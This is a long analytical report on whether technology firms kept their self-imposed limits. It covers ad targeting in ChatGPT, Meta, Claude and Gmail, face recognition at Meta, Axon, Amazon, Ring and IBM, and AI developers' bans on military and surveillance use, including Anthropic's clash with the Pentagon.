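OpenAI emailed European users on August 15 to say that ads would arrive later that month, initially without personalization. It would choose ads based on the topic of the current conversation and limited signals such as general location and device type, but not past chats or memories. It would ask each user to opt in before personalizing ads. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for help choosing a mattress and sees an ad beside the answer.

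In late October OpenAI still listed personalized ads as unavailable in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Ads there use the conversation and, according to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), location, time of day and device type. In the US, OpenAI could also use past chats and memory to choose ads unless users turned that off. Digiday reported that the terms in the UK, where ads began in June, allowed personalization from past chats, memory and advertisers' data for users who consented.

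Data protection law is the most likely explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for processing personal data, which includes using it to personalize ads. Digiday reports that Meta tried to avoid asking for consent, first by arguing that personalized ads were part of its contract with users. Regulators rejected this and fined Meta €390 million in January 2023. Meta then claimed a "legitimate interest", a basis that requires no permission, but that failed too. By the time OpenAI arrived, consent was the only safe basis left. OpenAI declined to comment to Digiday, so its reasons are unknown. Caution about a new market may also have played a part.

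The comparison is useful because the same firm sold the same product under the same principles on both sides of the Atlantic, and those principles allowed it to use past chats in either place. European users got stricter terms where the law required them.

The law did not require consent for every ad. OpenAI relies on legitimate interest for unpersonalized ads, although it processes what the user has just typed to choose them. Clara Westbrook, a data privacy lawyer at Arbor Law, told Digiday that people on cheaper plans might feel pushed to pay if they didn't want their data used for ads. OpenAI does offer a free option without ads, but it allows fewer messages and lacks image generation and deep research. The EU's data protection authorities have said that platforms should offer a genuinely free alternative without behavioral advertising, but nobody has yet ruled on whether this version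 counts.

### Meta's AI chats, Claude and Gmail

In October 2025 Meta announced that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads and posts they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chatted about hiking might then see ads for boots. Meta excluded sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics, and it left out the EU, the UK and South Korea at first. Users elsewhere could opt out only by not talking to the assistant. OpenAI uses chats more narrowly, to choose ads only within ChatGPT, and lets users turn personalization off. Meta had promised less, however, since it has long told people that their activity on its services shapes their ads.

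Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026, days before OpenAI's test began. It announced that Claude, its AI assistant, would remain free of ads, with no sponsored links beside conversations and no advertiser influence on its answers. This promise is much clearer than Altman's "last resort", and dropping it would be embarrassing because Anthropic advertised it during the Super Bowl. But the promise is still unilateral, and Anthropic allowed for a change by saying it would explain why if it ever had to revisit the decision.

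Anthropic can also keep the pledge at little cost, because most of its income comes from businesses and subscribers. That makes the pledge more believable for now, but it is too recent for Anthropic to have faced the pressure OpenAI did, with hundreds of millions of people using a free product. A large free audience or a fall in business sales would test the pledge better than the months since February have.

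Google made its rules on ad targeting in Gmail stricter. From the service's launch in 2004, it openly scanned the text of people's emails to choose ads. In June 2017 it announced that it would stop. The paid version for organizations was already exempt, but scanning in the free version could still put business customers off, so ending it helped Google sell to companies as well as benefiting free users. Gmail kept its ads, and Google could still target them using people's searches and their use of its other services.

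## Did limits on face recognition hold?

Limits on face recognition should be easier to check than limits on ad targeting, because users can usually tell when a product starts naming people but cannot see which data was used to choose an ad. Between 2019 and 2021 Axon, IBM, Amazon and Facebook each gave up or suspended some use of face recognition, while the doorbell camera maker Ring said it did not use it. All of them except Amazon have since adopted it in some form. Most of the firms' original statements allowed for this, so disputes are usually about whether the new use is the one the firm gave up.

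### Facebook's shutdown in 2021

From 2010, Facebook's face recognition system compared faces in photos and videos with stored face templates. It suggested people to tag and told people when they appeared in someone else's picture. In November 2021, Meta's head of AI announced in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* (Pesenti, 2021) that the company would shut the system down and delete the templates of more than a billion people.

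The announcement contained two limits, the first of which was precise and covered "the Face Recognition system on Facebook". The second was a "company-wide move" away from broad identification and toward "narrower forms of personal authentication", which check that a person is who they claim to be. Pesenti listed uses that Meta still considered acceptable, including helping people back into locked accounts, verifying identity for financial products and unlocking a device. He also mentioned preventing fraud and impersonation, and said Meta would keep exploring recognition that runs entirely on a person's device.

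Meta kept its recognition software, DeepFace, according to JURIST's *Facebook shuts down facial recognition program following $650M settlement* (2021). Deleting the face templates still mattered, because Meta could not switch the old system back on without them. But it also kept the photos and could compute new templates from them.

Pesenti attributed the decision to growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. He did not mention lawsuits, although a court had approved a $650 million settlement with Illinois users earlier that year. Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC also required "affirmative express consent" before the company scanned users' faces, according to Gizmodo (2026). The effects of these pressures are hard to separate. The Illinois case made the old system expensive, but Facebook had already moved to asking for consent, so it could probably have kept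 a smaller version.

The shutdown took a useful feature away from blind users. Facebook's automatic image descriptions had named people in about 4% of photos, but afterward they could give only the number of people. Pesenti acknowledged this loss and decided that the concerns outweighed it.

### The return for scam ads and locked accounts

Face recognition returned to Facebook and Instagram in October 2024, almost three years later. Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024) describes two uses. The first is detecting "celeb bait", ads in which scammers use a celebrity's picture to lure people to a fraudulent website. When Meta's systems flag a suspected ad, they compare the face in it with the celebrity's profile pictures, and Meta blocks the ad if the face matches and the ad is a scam. The second is verifying people who have lost access to an account, by comparing a short video they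 upload of themselves with the account's profile pictures. Meta said it deletes the facial data from both comparisons immediately.

Meta's reason was that scammers keep changing their methods. Fortune (2024) suggested Meta hoped people would accept a polarizing technology more readily if it helped them keep control of their accounts.

Account recovery does not loosen the 2021 limit, because Pesenti had named it as an acceptable use. It is less clear whether the scam check does. He had also named preventing fraud and impersonation as acceptable uses, but he had said that people should decide for themselves whether and how such products use their faces. In the first countries to get the check, Meta enrolled celebrities itself and let them opt out. This gave them less control than users had in the last years of the old tagging system, which required them to opt in. Few of these celebrities are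 likely to object, though, because scammers are already impersonating them.

Meta gave people more control in Europe. When it brought the scam check to the UK and the EU in March 2025, after talks with regulators, it asked public figures to opt in. Reuters had reported in October 2024 that the first rollout would exclude the UK, the EU, South Korea, Texas and Illinois. Texas and Illinois have the most costly biometric privacy laws of any US states.

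In September 2025 Meta said it would expand the program by using face recognition against accounts impersonating public figures in the EU, the UK and South Korea, and that it planned to extend the technology further on Instagram. By then the program was protecting nearly 500,000 people. Meta reported that user complaints about celebrity scam ads had fallen by 22% in the first half of 2025, but it had also introduced other measures against them, so face recognition may explain only part of the drop. All these uses fight fraud, so the program has grown but stayed within the purposes that Pesenti named.

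### NameTag and the smart glasses

Meta also sells camera glasses with an AI assistant, under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. In February 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Meta planned to add face recognition to them as soon as that year. The feature, internally called NameTag, would let wearers identify people and ask the assistant about them. Mark Zuckerberg wanted it to set the glasses apart from rivals and make the assistant more useful, according to MacRumors' summary of the report, *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026).

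An internal Meta memo recommended launching in a "dynamic political environment" in which the civil society groups most likely to attack the company would be busy with other concerns. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* reported that Meta considered releasing the feature first at a conference for blind people. The memo is unusually direct evidence of motive. It suggests that Meta expected the public to object much as it had in 2021, and planned to launch when objections would carry less weight.

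On the day of the *Times* report, EPIC (2026), the privacy group that had fought the WhatsApp data transfer, asked the FTC and state authorities to keep the feature off the market. In March Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter in which three Democratic senators quoted the 2021 announcement to Zuckerberg. They asked how Meta would get consent from bystanders, and whether it would match their faces to Facebook and Instagram profiles. In April the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026) published a coalition letter noting that two Harvard students had combined Meta's glasses with a commercial face recognition tool in 2024 and identified strangers on the Boston subway. Meta's restraint therefore never fully protected bystanders, but a built-in feature would make such searches far easier.

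Meta replied that if it were to release the feature, it would first take "a very thoughtful approach" (The Washington Times, 2026). But much of the software was already on people's phones. WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported on June 4 that Meta had been adding NameTag components since January to the glasses' companion app, which users had downloaded more than 50 million times. Two outside researchers reproduced the main findings.

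One AI model in the app detected a face, a second cropped the image, and a third turned the face into a template. If Meta had switched the feature on, the app would have compared that template with others stored on the phone and alerted the wearer to a match. It would have saved unrecognized faces in a folder marked "pending". Meta could update the database on the phone, so it would still have had some influence over whom the glasses could recognize.

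On June 5 Meta released a version of the app with nearly all of this code removed. It did not explain why or say whether it had planned the removal before the article. Its vice president of communications, Andy Stone, had said that "the feature does not exist", according to WIRED, and later called it "purely exploratory", according to virtual.reality.news.

NameTag falls outside the first limit of 2021, which applied to the photo-tagging system that Facebook shut down, not to glasses. Pesenti had even mentioned future devices and recognition that runs on them. But the second limit was a move away from identifying people. NameTag identifies people, so launching it would loosen that limit on any reasonable reading. Meta has not launched it, so the limit still stands, but only narrowly.

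Meta has done worse at keeping a smaller commitment. In 2021 Pesenti wrote that Meta would "continue to be public about intended use" when it considered future applications of this kind. That is hard to reconcile with putting the software on millions of phones without announcing it. Meta can fairly answer that companies often ship unfinished code they never activate, and that an experiment has no intended use yet, but its internal discussion of a launch date weakens that answer.

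In July Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the company was still exploring the feature. He said blind users most often ask for help knowing who is in the room, and that people with brain injuries want to be reminded whom they are talking to. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes him as saying that these users are "not asking for a global central database of faces", only for the people they know. This is a serious reason, and a feature limited to people who had agreed to it would worry far fewer critics. But blind users wanted the same thing in 2021, when Meta took it away, and the main change since then is that Meta now has glasses to sell.

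### Axon and the Edmonton police

Axon, which makes Tasers, is also the leading supplier of body cameras to US police. In 2018 it set up an ethics board of outside experts. In its first report, published in June 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras. It said that, at the least, police should not use the technology until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups.

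Axon accepted the recommendation, saying it would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time" and would continue its research. The limit therefore covered only the present, and Axon never promised to consult the board again before changing course. The board would also have been poorly placed to object, because nine of its members resigned in June 2022 after Axon announced plans for drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks earlier, the board had voted 8 to 4 against even a limited pilot of the drones, and the members who resigned said they had pleaded with the company to pull back.

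The trial in Edmonton, Canada, began in December 2025, six and a half years after the report. Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes it as a limited test of whether the technology worked. The force was the first in the world to test Axon's version, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*, although three forces in Ontario already used face recognition from another supplier, Idemia.

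Up to 50 officers took part in the Canadian police trial. According to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025), their cameras looked for faces only when an officer began investigating or enforcing the law, then captured anyone within about four feet and sent the images to a cloud service. The software did not alert the officer to a match. It compared the faces with a "high risk" watch list of about 7,000 people, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado. These rules are much narrower than those of a live system that tells officers whom to stop, but the cameras scanned people who were not on any list and had not agreed to be scanned.

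Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, described the trial as early field research, not a product launch. He is right on the literal wording, since Axon had promised only not to sell the feature and had said it would keep studying it. The board's conditions are a better test of whether Axon has kept the substance of its promise. Axon says the technology has improved since 2019, but acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can make it less accurate for people with darker skin. So one of the board's conditions may still be unmet.

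Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board, told the Associated Press he was concerned that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert review. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police force's privacy assessment on the day the force announced the trial, which left her no time to influence the trial's design. In April 2026, Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) still described the trial as under way. That month, Kate Robertson, a researcher at the group, called it probably the riskiest police surveillance program of its kind she had seen in Canada.

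Axon has loosened its limit on face recognition, though the limit's wording allowed this. No police officer wore an Axon camera that matched faces in 2019, but up to 50 did in December 2025. Smith said the company would apply what it learned to further tests, including in the United States.

### Amazon's pause on police use

Amazon sells face recognition as part of Rekognition, its online image analysis service. On June 10, 2020, during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced "a one-year moratorium on police use" of the technology. Researchers and civil liberties groups had criticized its accuracy for two years. Amazon said the pause might give Congress time to pass suitable rules. Amazon exempted organizations that use the software to find missing children and victims of human trafficking.

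Congress passed no such law. In May 2021, shortly before its one-year ban was due to end, Amazon extended it indefinitely, according to The Record's *Facebook to drop Face Recognition*. Amazon could have let the ban lapse without breaking its promise. This is the one clear case in this group of a firm tightening its limit.

Under Amazon's terms, the pause applies only to police departments that use Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and it allows searches for missing people. It does not cover the service's functions for labeling objects, reading text and detecting nudity. In 2020 Amazon also left unclear whether "police" included federal agencies.

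In January 2024, the news site FedScoop reported that the US Justice Department had listed an FBI project using Rekognition. The department described the project's purpose as reviewing lawfully obtained images and videos for nudity, weapons, explosives and other identifying information. Finding the first three does not require face comparison, but "other identifying information" could include faces. The listing shows that a federal law enforcement agency can be a Rekognition customer while Amazon's pause is in force. It does not show that the FBI compared faces, so it does not show that Amazon broke its promise.

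Amazon has probably kept the promise it made to the public in 2020, at least for local police. Outsiders can't verify this, because only Amazon and its customers know which functions each customer uses.

### Ring's doorbells

Amazon also owns Ring, whose doorbells and cameras record people who come to the door. In 2019, after reporters found that Ring had worked on face recognition, the company said it did not use the technology. It told Senator Markey that year that it had considered the feature but had not released it. These statements described Ring's products at the time and did not rule out adding face recognition later.

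In December 2025 Ring released Familiar Faces in the US. Camera owners can name up to 50 people, such as relatives or a regular delivery driver, and the app's alerts then show who is at the door instead of reporting an unknown person. Ring said the feature was meant to make alerts more useful and reduce unwanted ones. The feature is off by default, and Ring says it deletes unnamed faces after 30 days.

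Ring broke no promise by adding the feature, but the old assurance no longer holds. At least from a visitor's point of view, the wrong person gives consent, because the owner decides to switch the feature on and the friend, neighbor or canvasser whose face the software scans has no say.

Ring's limits on police access have changed more often. For several years police could use its Neighbors app to ask residents for video. Ring ended these requests in January 2024, saying it wanted to concentrate on other uses of the app, but it did not promise to end them permanently. Police could still obtain video with a warrant or in an emergency. Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, returned to run the company in 2025 and renewed its emphasis on crime prevention. By that autumn police could again ask for video, through a partnership with Axon. Owners choose whether to send any.

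In October 2025 Ring announced another partnership, with Flock Safety, a company whose cameras read license plates for police. It would have let police forces that use Flock's software request Ring videos too. The two companies canceled the plan on February 12, 2026, four days after Ring ran a Super Bowl ad that showed neighborhood cameras working together to find a lost dog. Many viewers could easily imagine the same network being used to find a person.

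Ring's explanation was that the work with Flock would have taken far more time and resources than expected. It added that the connection had never gone live, so no customer's video had reached Flock. The protest probably mattered, given the timing, but its effect was limited, since the Axon partnership and Familiar Faces both continued.

### IBM

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress in June 2020 that the company no longer offered "general purpose" face recognition software, and that it opposed using any such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. In 2023 *The Verge* and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had won a £54.7 million contract to build a biometric system for the UK Home Office. The system would match fingerprints first and faces later, for police and immigration officers. IBM said it had kept its commitment, because the system compared suspects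 with a database of photos and fingerprints and could not process the video needed to pick faces out of a crowd. IBM's claim is consistent with the words "general purpose", which exclude an off-the-shelf product but not a custom one. But people who had read in 2020 that IBM was leaving the face recognition business had good reason to be surprised by the contract.

### What the biometric privacy laws changed

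Illinois has the strictest biometric law in the US. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company must inform people and get their written consent before it collects a scan of their face. Individuals can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. Across millions of users, those sums soon become large even for Meta. The law has also forced Google, TikTok and the face search company Clearview AI into large settlements, according to MLex. In another Illinois case, a federal judge recently rejected Meta's argument that a newer California privacy law should apply instead.

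Texas has a similar law, but only its attorney general can enforce it. The state brought its first case under the law in February 2022, when it sued Meta three months after the announced shutdown. Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion in July 2024. Axios' *Meta's new facial recognition helps recover accounts, spot fake ads* (2024) mentioned the settlement when it reported the return of face recognition three months later. The penalty did not stop Meta from using the technology again, but it may have influenced where and how Meta used it.

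The effect is clearest in the places that companies leave out. Meta omitted Texas and Illinois from its first rollout in 2024. Ring did not offer Familiar Faces in either state, or in Portland, Oregon, where a city ordinance restricts private companies' use of face recognition. Neither company had promised people in those places more than it had promised everyone else.

The laws can also be used before a product launches. The Texas attorney general opened an investigation into Meta's glasses on May 20, 2026, two weeks before WIRED found the NameTag code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Attorney General investigation into Meta* (2026). In September parents in Illinois and California sued Meta on behalf of their children, alleging that it unlawfully used children's Facebook and Instagram photos for the glasses' recognition software and to train image-generating AI models. They seek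 the Illinois sums for each violation, according to The A.V. Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. Meta says the suit is without merit. The parents may have difficulty proving that Meta collected anyone's face through a feature it never switched on, but their claim about AI training does not depend on the glasses.

In August 2024 Illinois weakened its biometric privacy law by limiting each person to one payment for repeated scans by the same company. Firms can now more easily estimate the most they could owe and decide whether a feature is worth that cost.

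The Illinois law also exempts contractors working for state and local government, so it offers little protection against face recognition that a company runs for the police. Other laws fill this gap only in some places. San Francisco banned police use of the technology in 2019, and California banned it on police body cameras from January 2020 until the ban expired in 2023. Axon's own limit applied "at this time" and had no end date that outsiders could watch for.

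## Did AI developers keep their bans on military and surveillance use?

An AI developer that refuses the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) may lose far more than the sale a camera maker might lose by refusing a police force, because the federal government can also punish the developer. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google each loosened a ban on military uses of their AI. Anthropic also loosened its rules for the military, but in early 2026 it refused to drop the last two, and the government then tried to shut it out of federal work.

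### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies forbade "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. In the next version, OpenAI told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, and dropped "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the change on January 12.

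The old wording seemed to ban any military use, while the new wording bans weapons and injury, which leaves a military free to analyze reports, write software and process purchase orders. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of military technology, told The Intercept that the new wording also allows support for the command systems around a weapon. She thought it would be "disingenuous" to support those systems and claim no part in the weapon's use.

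OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which was part of a rewrite meant to make the page "clearer" and "more readable". A spokesperson later explained that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. Army Technology quotes the company as saying it "was not clear" whether the old policy allowed such work. The old ban was very broad, so the complaint was fair, but an exception for defensive security would have resolved it. Palazzolo noted in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the narrower rule could open the lucrative defense market to OpenAI.

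TechRadar reported, citing OpenAI employees, that even under the old ban the Pentagon had used OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which had a license to the technology and did not apply OpenAI's policies.

In mid-2025 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI signed about a year and a half after it dropped its ban on military use. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of documents that the news site sued to obtain.

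### What "any lawful use" does to a restriction

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under that language, a developer can't forbid any use the law allows, and use restrictions matter mainly when they forbid something lawful. The developer also loses its say in doubtful cases, because the Pentagon's own lawyers decide what is lawful, and the limits change whenever the government changes its rules.

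The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought Americans' location data from commercial sellers without a warrant, and the Pentagon has said the agency's lawyers approved the purchases, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). Using an AI model to combine such data into a profile of each person might therefore count as a lawful use.

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its system on classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) announced three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract language OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department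 policy requires human control". The contract therefore makes a red line that OpenAI stated without exceptions depend on rules that the Pentagon partly writes.

OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. In the published extract, however, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a date that would identify which version applies.

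OpenAI's technical safeguards could restrain the Pentagon more than a written rule alone would, provided that OpenAI is willing to use them. The models run only in the cloud, not on weapons themselves. OpenAI operates and updates its own filters, its security-cleared staff take part, and it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. But Sam Altman reportedly told employees that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology.

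After several days of criticism, OpenAI added a clause saying the system must not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including deliberate tracking with commercially bought data. This appears to forbid something the Pentagon considers legal. The clause's weak point is the word "intentionally", because US agencies have long argued that they may collect Americans' data while targeting foreigners, and they call such collection incidental. Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel whose political group receives money from Anthropic, doubted that the Pentagon would count building dossiers on citizens as "surveillance".

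OpenAI has not published the full contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) found a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was the Pentagon's draft and that it had rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon said that no active contract with OpenAI contains it. A government lawyer had confirmed the document as final but then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon blacked out the whole passage in the version signed on February 27, so outsiders cannot check whether that version contains the phrase.

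The agreement also loosened a rule that OpenAI had kept in 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson said that year that nobody, "including the military", could use its technology to develop or use weapons. Under the published text, the Pentagon may now do so if it stays within the law and the three red lines.

### Google after Project Maven

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and that June it published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

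Google removed its list of banned AI uses in February 2025. In its place, the company promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The text no longer names specific uses that an outsider could look for. Google's leaders justified the change by citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development.

Google signed its Pentagon contract five months after dropping the pledge, which had lasted more than six years. According to The Intercept, Google agreed to brief the department on how US adversaries use AI and to run seminars on "responsible AI". The 2018 principles would probably have allowed much of this, since they never ruled out all military work. Prototypes for "warfighting" are harder to reconcile with those principles. Google later agreed to put its tools on classified networks, but the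 government has not released the terms of that agreement.

### Meta's exception for Llama

Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models, which people can download and run on their own computers, prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 Meta announced an exception for US defense and national security agencies and for contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It made the same exception for some close allies. Meta kept the ban in the policy for everyone else.

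Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older Llama model. Meta said this use was unauthorized, but it could not take back a model they had already downloaded. The ban therefore mostly restrained those who chose to obey it, such as cautious American contractors. This was a good argument for the exception, but also for the view that the original ban had promised more than Meta could deliver.

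### Anthropic's last two limits

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them a looser usage policy than it gave commercial customers. By January 2026 the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's later lawsuit. The policy always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

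In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it must drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" before Claude could join a new military AI platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its limits on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

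Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare it a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Judge Rita Lin later noted that these threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

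The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. He formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3. The law he cited lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage its systems. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received the label before.

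### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it during an operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not reach a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. By then, the government was instead arguing that an update could be sabotaged. Lin also cited an email about a new contract in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote "I think we are very close here" the day after the designation.

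The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the challenge under the other law. In May, two of the three judges hearing the case stressed how unpredictable AI models are, while the third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. The Pentagon reviewed the designation and reaffirmed it in June, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026).

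On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic, with Henderson dissenting. The majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority agreed with the government that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

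That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI agreement. OpenAI runs and updates filters on the Pentagon's use of its models, which seems to give it more influence than Anthropic had. The government says it does not trust Anthropic. But that distrust grew out of a dispute over use restrictions, so the ruling makes it riskier for any supplier to insist on them. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint about uncertainty for contractors.

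Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On November 20, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

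### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's order. US forces kept using Claude, including for "target identification", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven grew out of the project Google left in 2018. Palantir now supplied its software, which reportedly ran Claude.

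One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Journalists citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part, he said that he did not know and that a human makes the final decision.

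Even if Claude helped select the school, this would not clearly have broken Anthropic's rules, which forbid lethal autonomous warfare but do not forbid people from using Claude to help choose targets. Anthropic also could not have found out, because the company cannot see what the military asks Claude, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found. A monitoring tool in the government version gives requests risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot block requests. The judge called the restrictions "a purely contractual limit".

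The remaining option was to ask the customer, which also carried a risk. As part of his case against Anthropic, Michael complained that one of its executives had questioned how the military used Claude during an operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. A developer that has to ask whether a customer is keeping its rules will not ask often if the customer treats the question as hostile.

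### Who should set the limits?

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can stop funding a war, but neither can remove a company's chief executive. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that the military faces uncertainty when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". As an example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits.

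Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private companies to have power over wartime decisions that belong to states. Amodei also accepted the principle, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, "makes military decisions".

This argument is strong against a company that wants to approve operations, but weaker against one that will not sell its product for certain uses. The government can buy from someone else, and Lin wrote that nobody disputed its right to do so. Amodei had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The argument would be stronger if Claude had no substitute, or if every developer imposed the same limits, because private rules would then work almost like laws nobody had voted for. After its talks with Anthropic broke down, the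 Pentagon quickly reached agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

However, a limit has an effect only when a customer wants to do what it forbids, so a ban that a developer drops as soon as a buyer asks restricts no one. Anthropic also refused to allow Claude's use in autonomous weapons partly because of what it knew about how Claude fails, and a manufacturer does not make defense policy by warning customers against using a product beyond its tested abilities.

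Amodei argued that existing law does not cover the domestic surveillance that AI now makes possible. Until Congress acts, "any lawful use" therefore lets the military conduct it. The Pentagon can reply that the phrase simply defers to the laws Congress has passed, which would be a good answer if those laws covered what AI can now do.

### Commercial pressure, state pressure or a change of view?

OpenAI seems to have deleted its ban on military use in 2024 mostly for commercial reasons. No government is known to have threatened it, and it was already working with DARPA and could see a large market. Google and Meta were entering the same market, but they also argued on principle that the United States and other democracies need strong AI while rivals such as China develop their own. They may well have believed this, but dropping the limits also served their revenue, so their decisions don't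 show which mattered more. Some employees had not changed their minds. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

The state pressure on Anthropic is documented. In its April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the appeals court called the company's refusal the "impetus" for the designation. Competition made the threat more effective. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

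OpenAI's motives in 2026 were probably mixed. On the day Anthropic's deadline expired, it signed a deal that Altman called "definitely rushed", and it gained business that Anthropic was losing. But it also said it wanted to calm relations between the government and AI companies. It asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and told the government that Anthropic should not receive the label.

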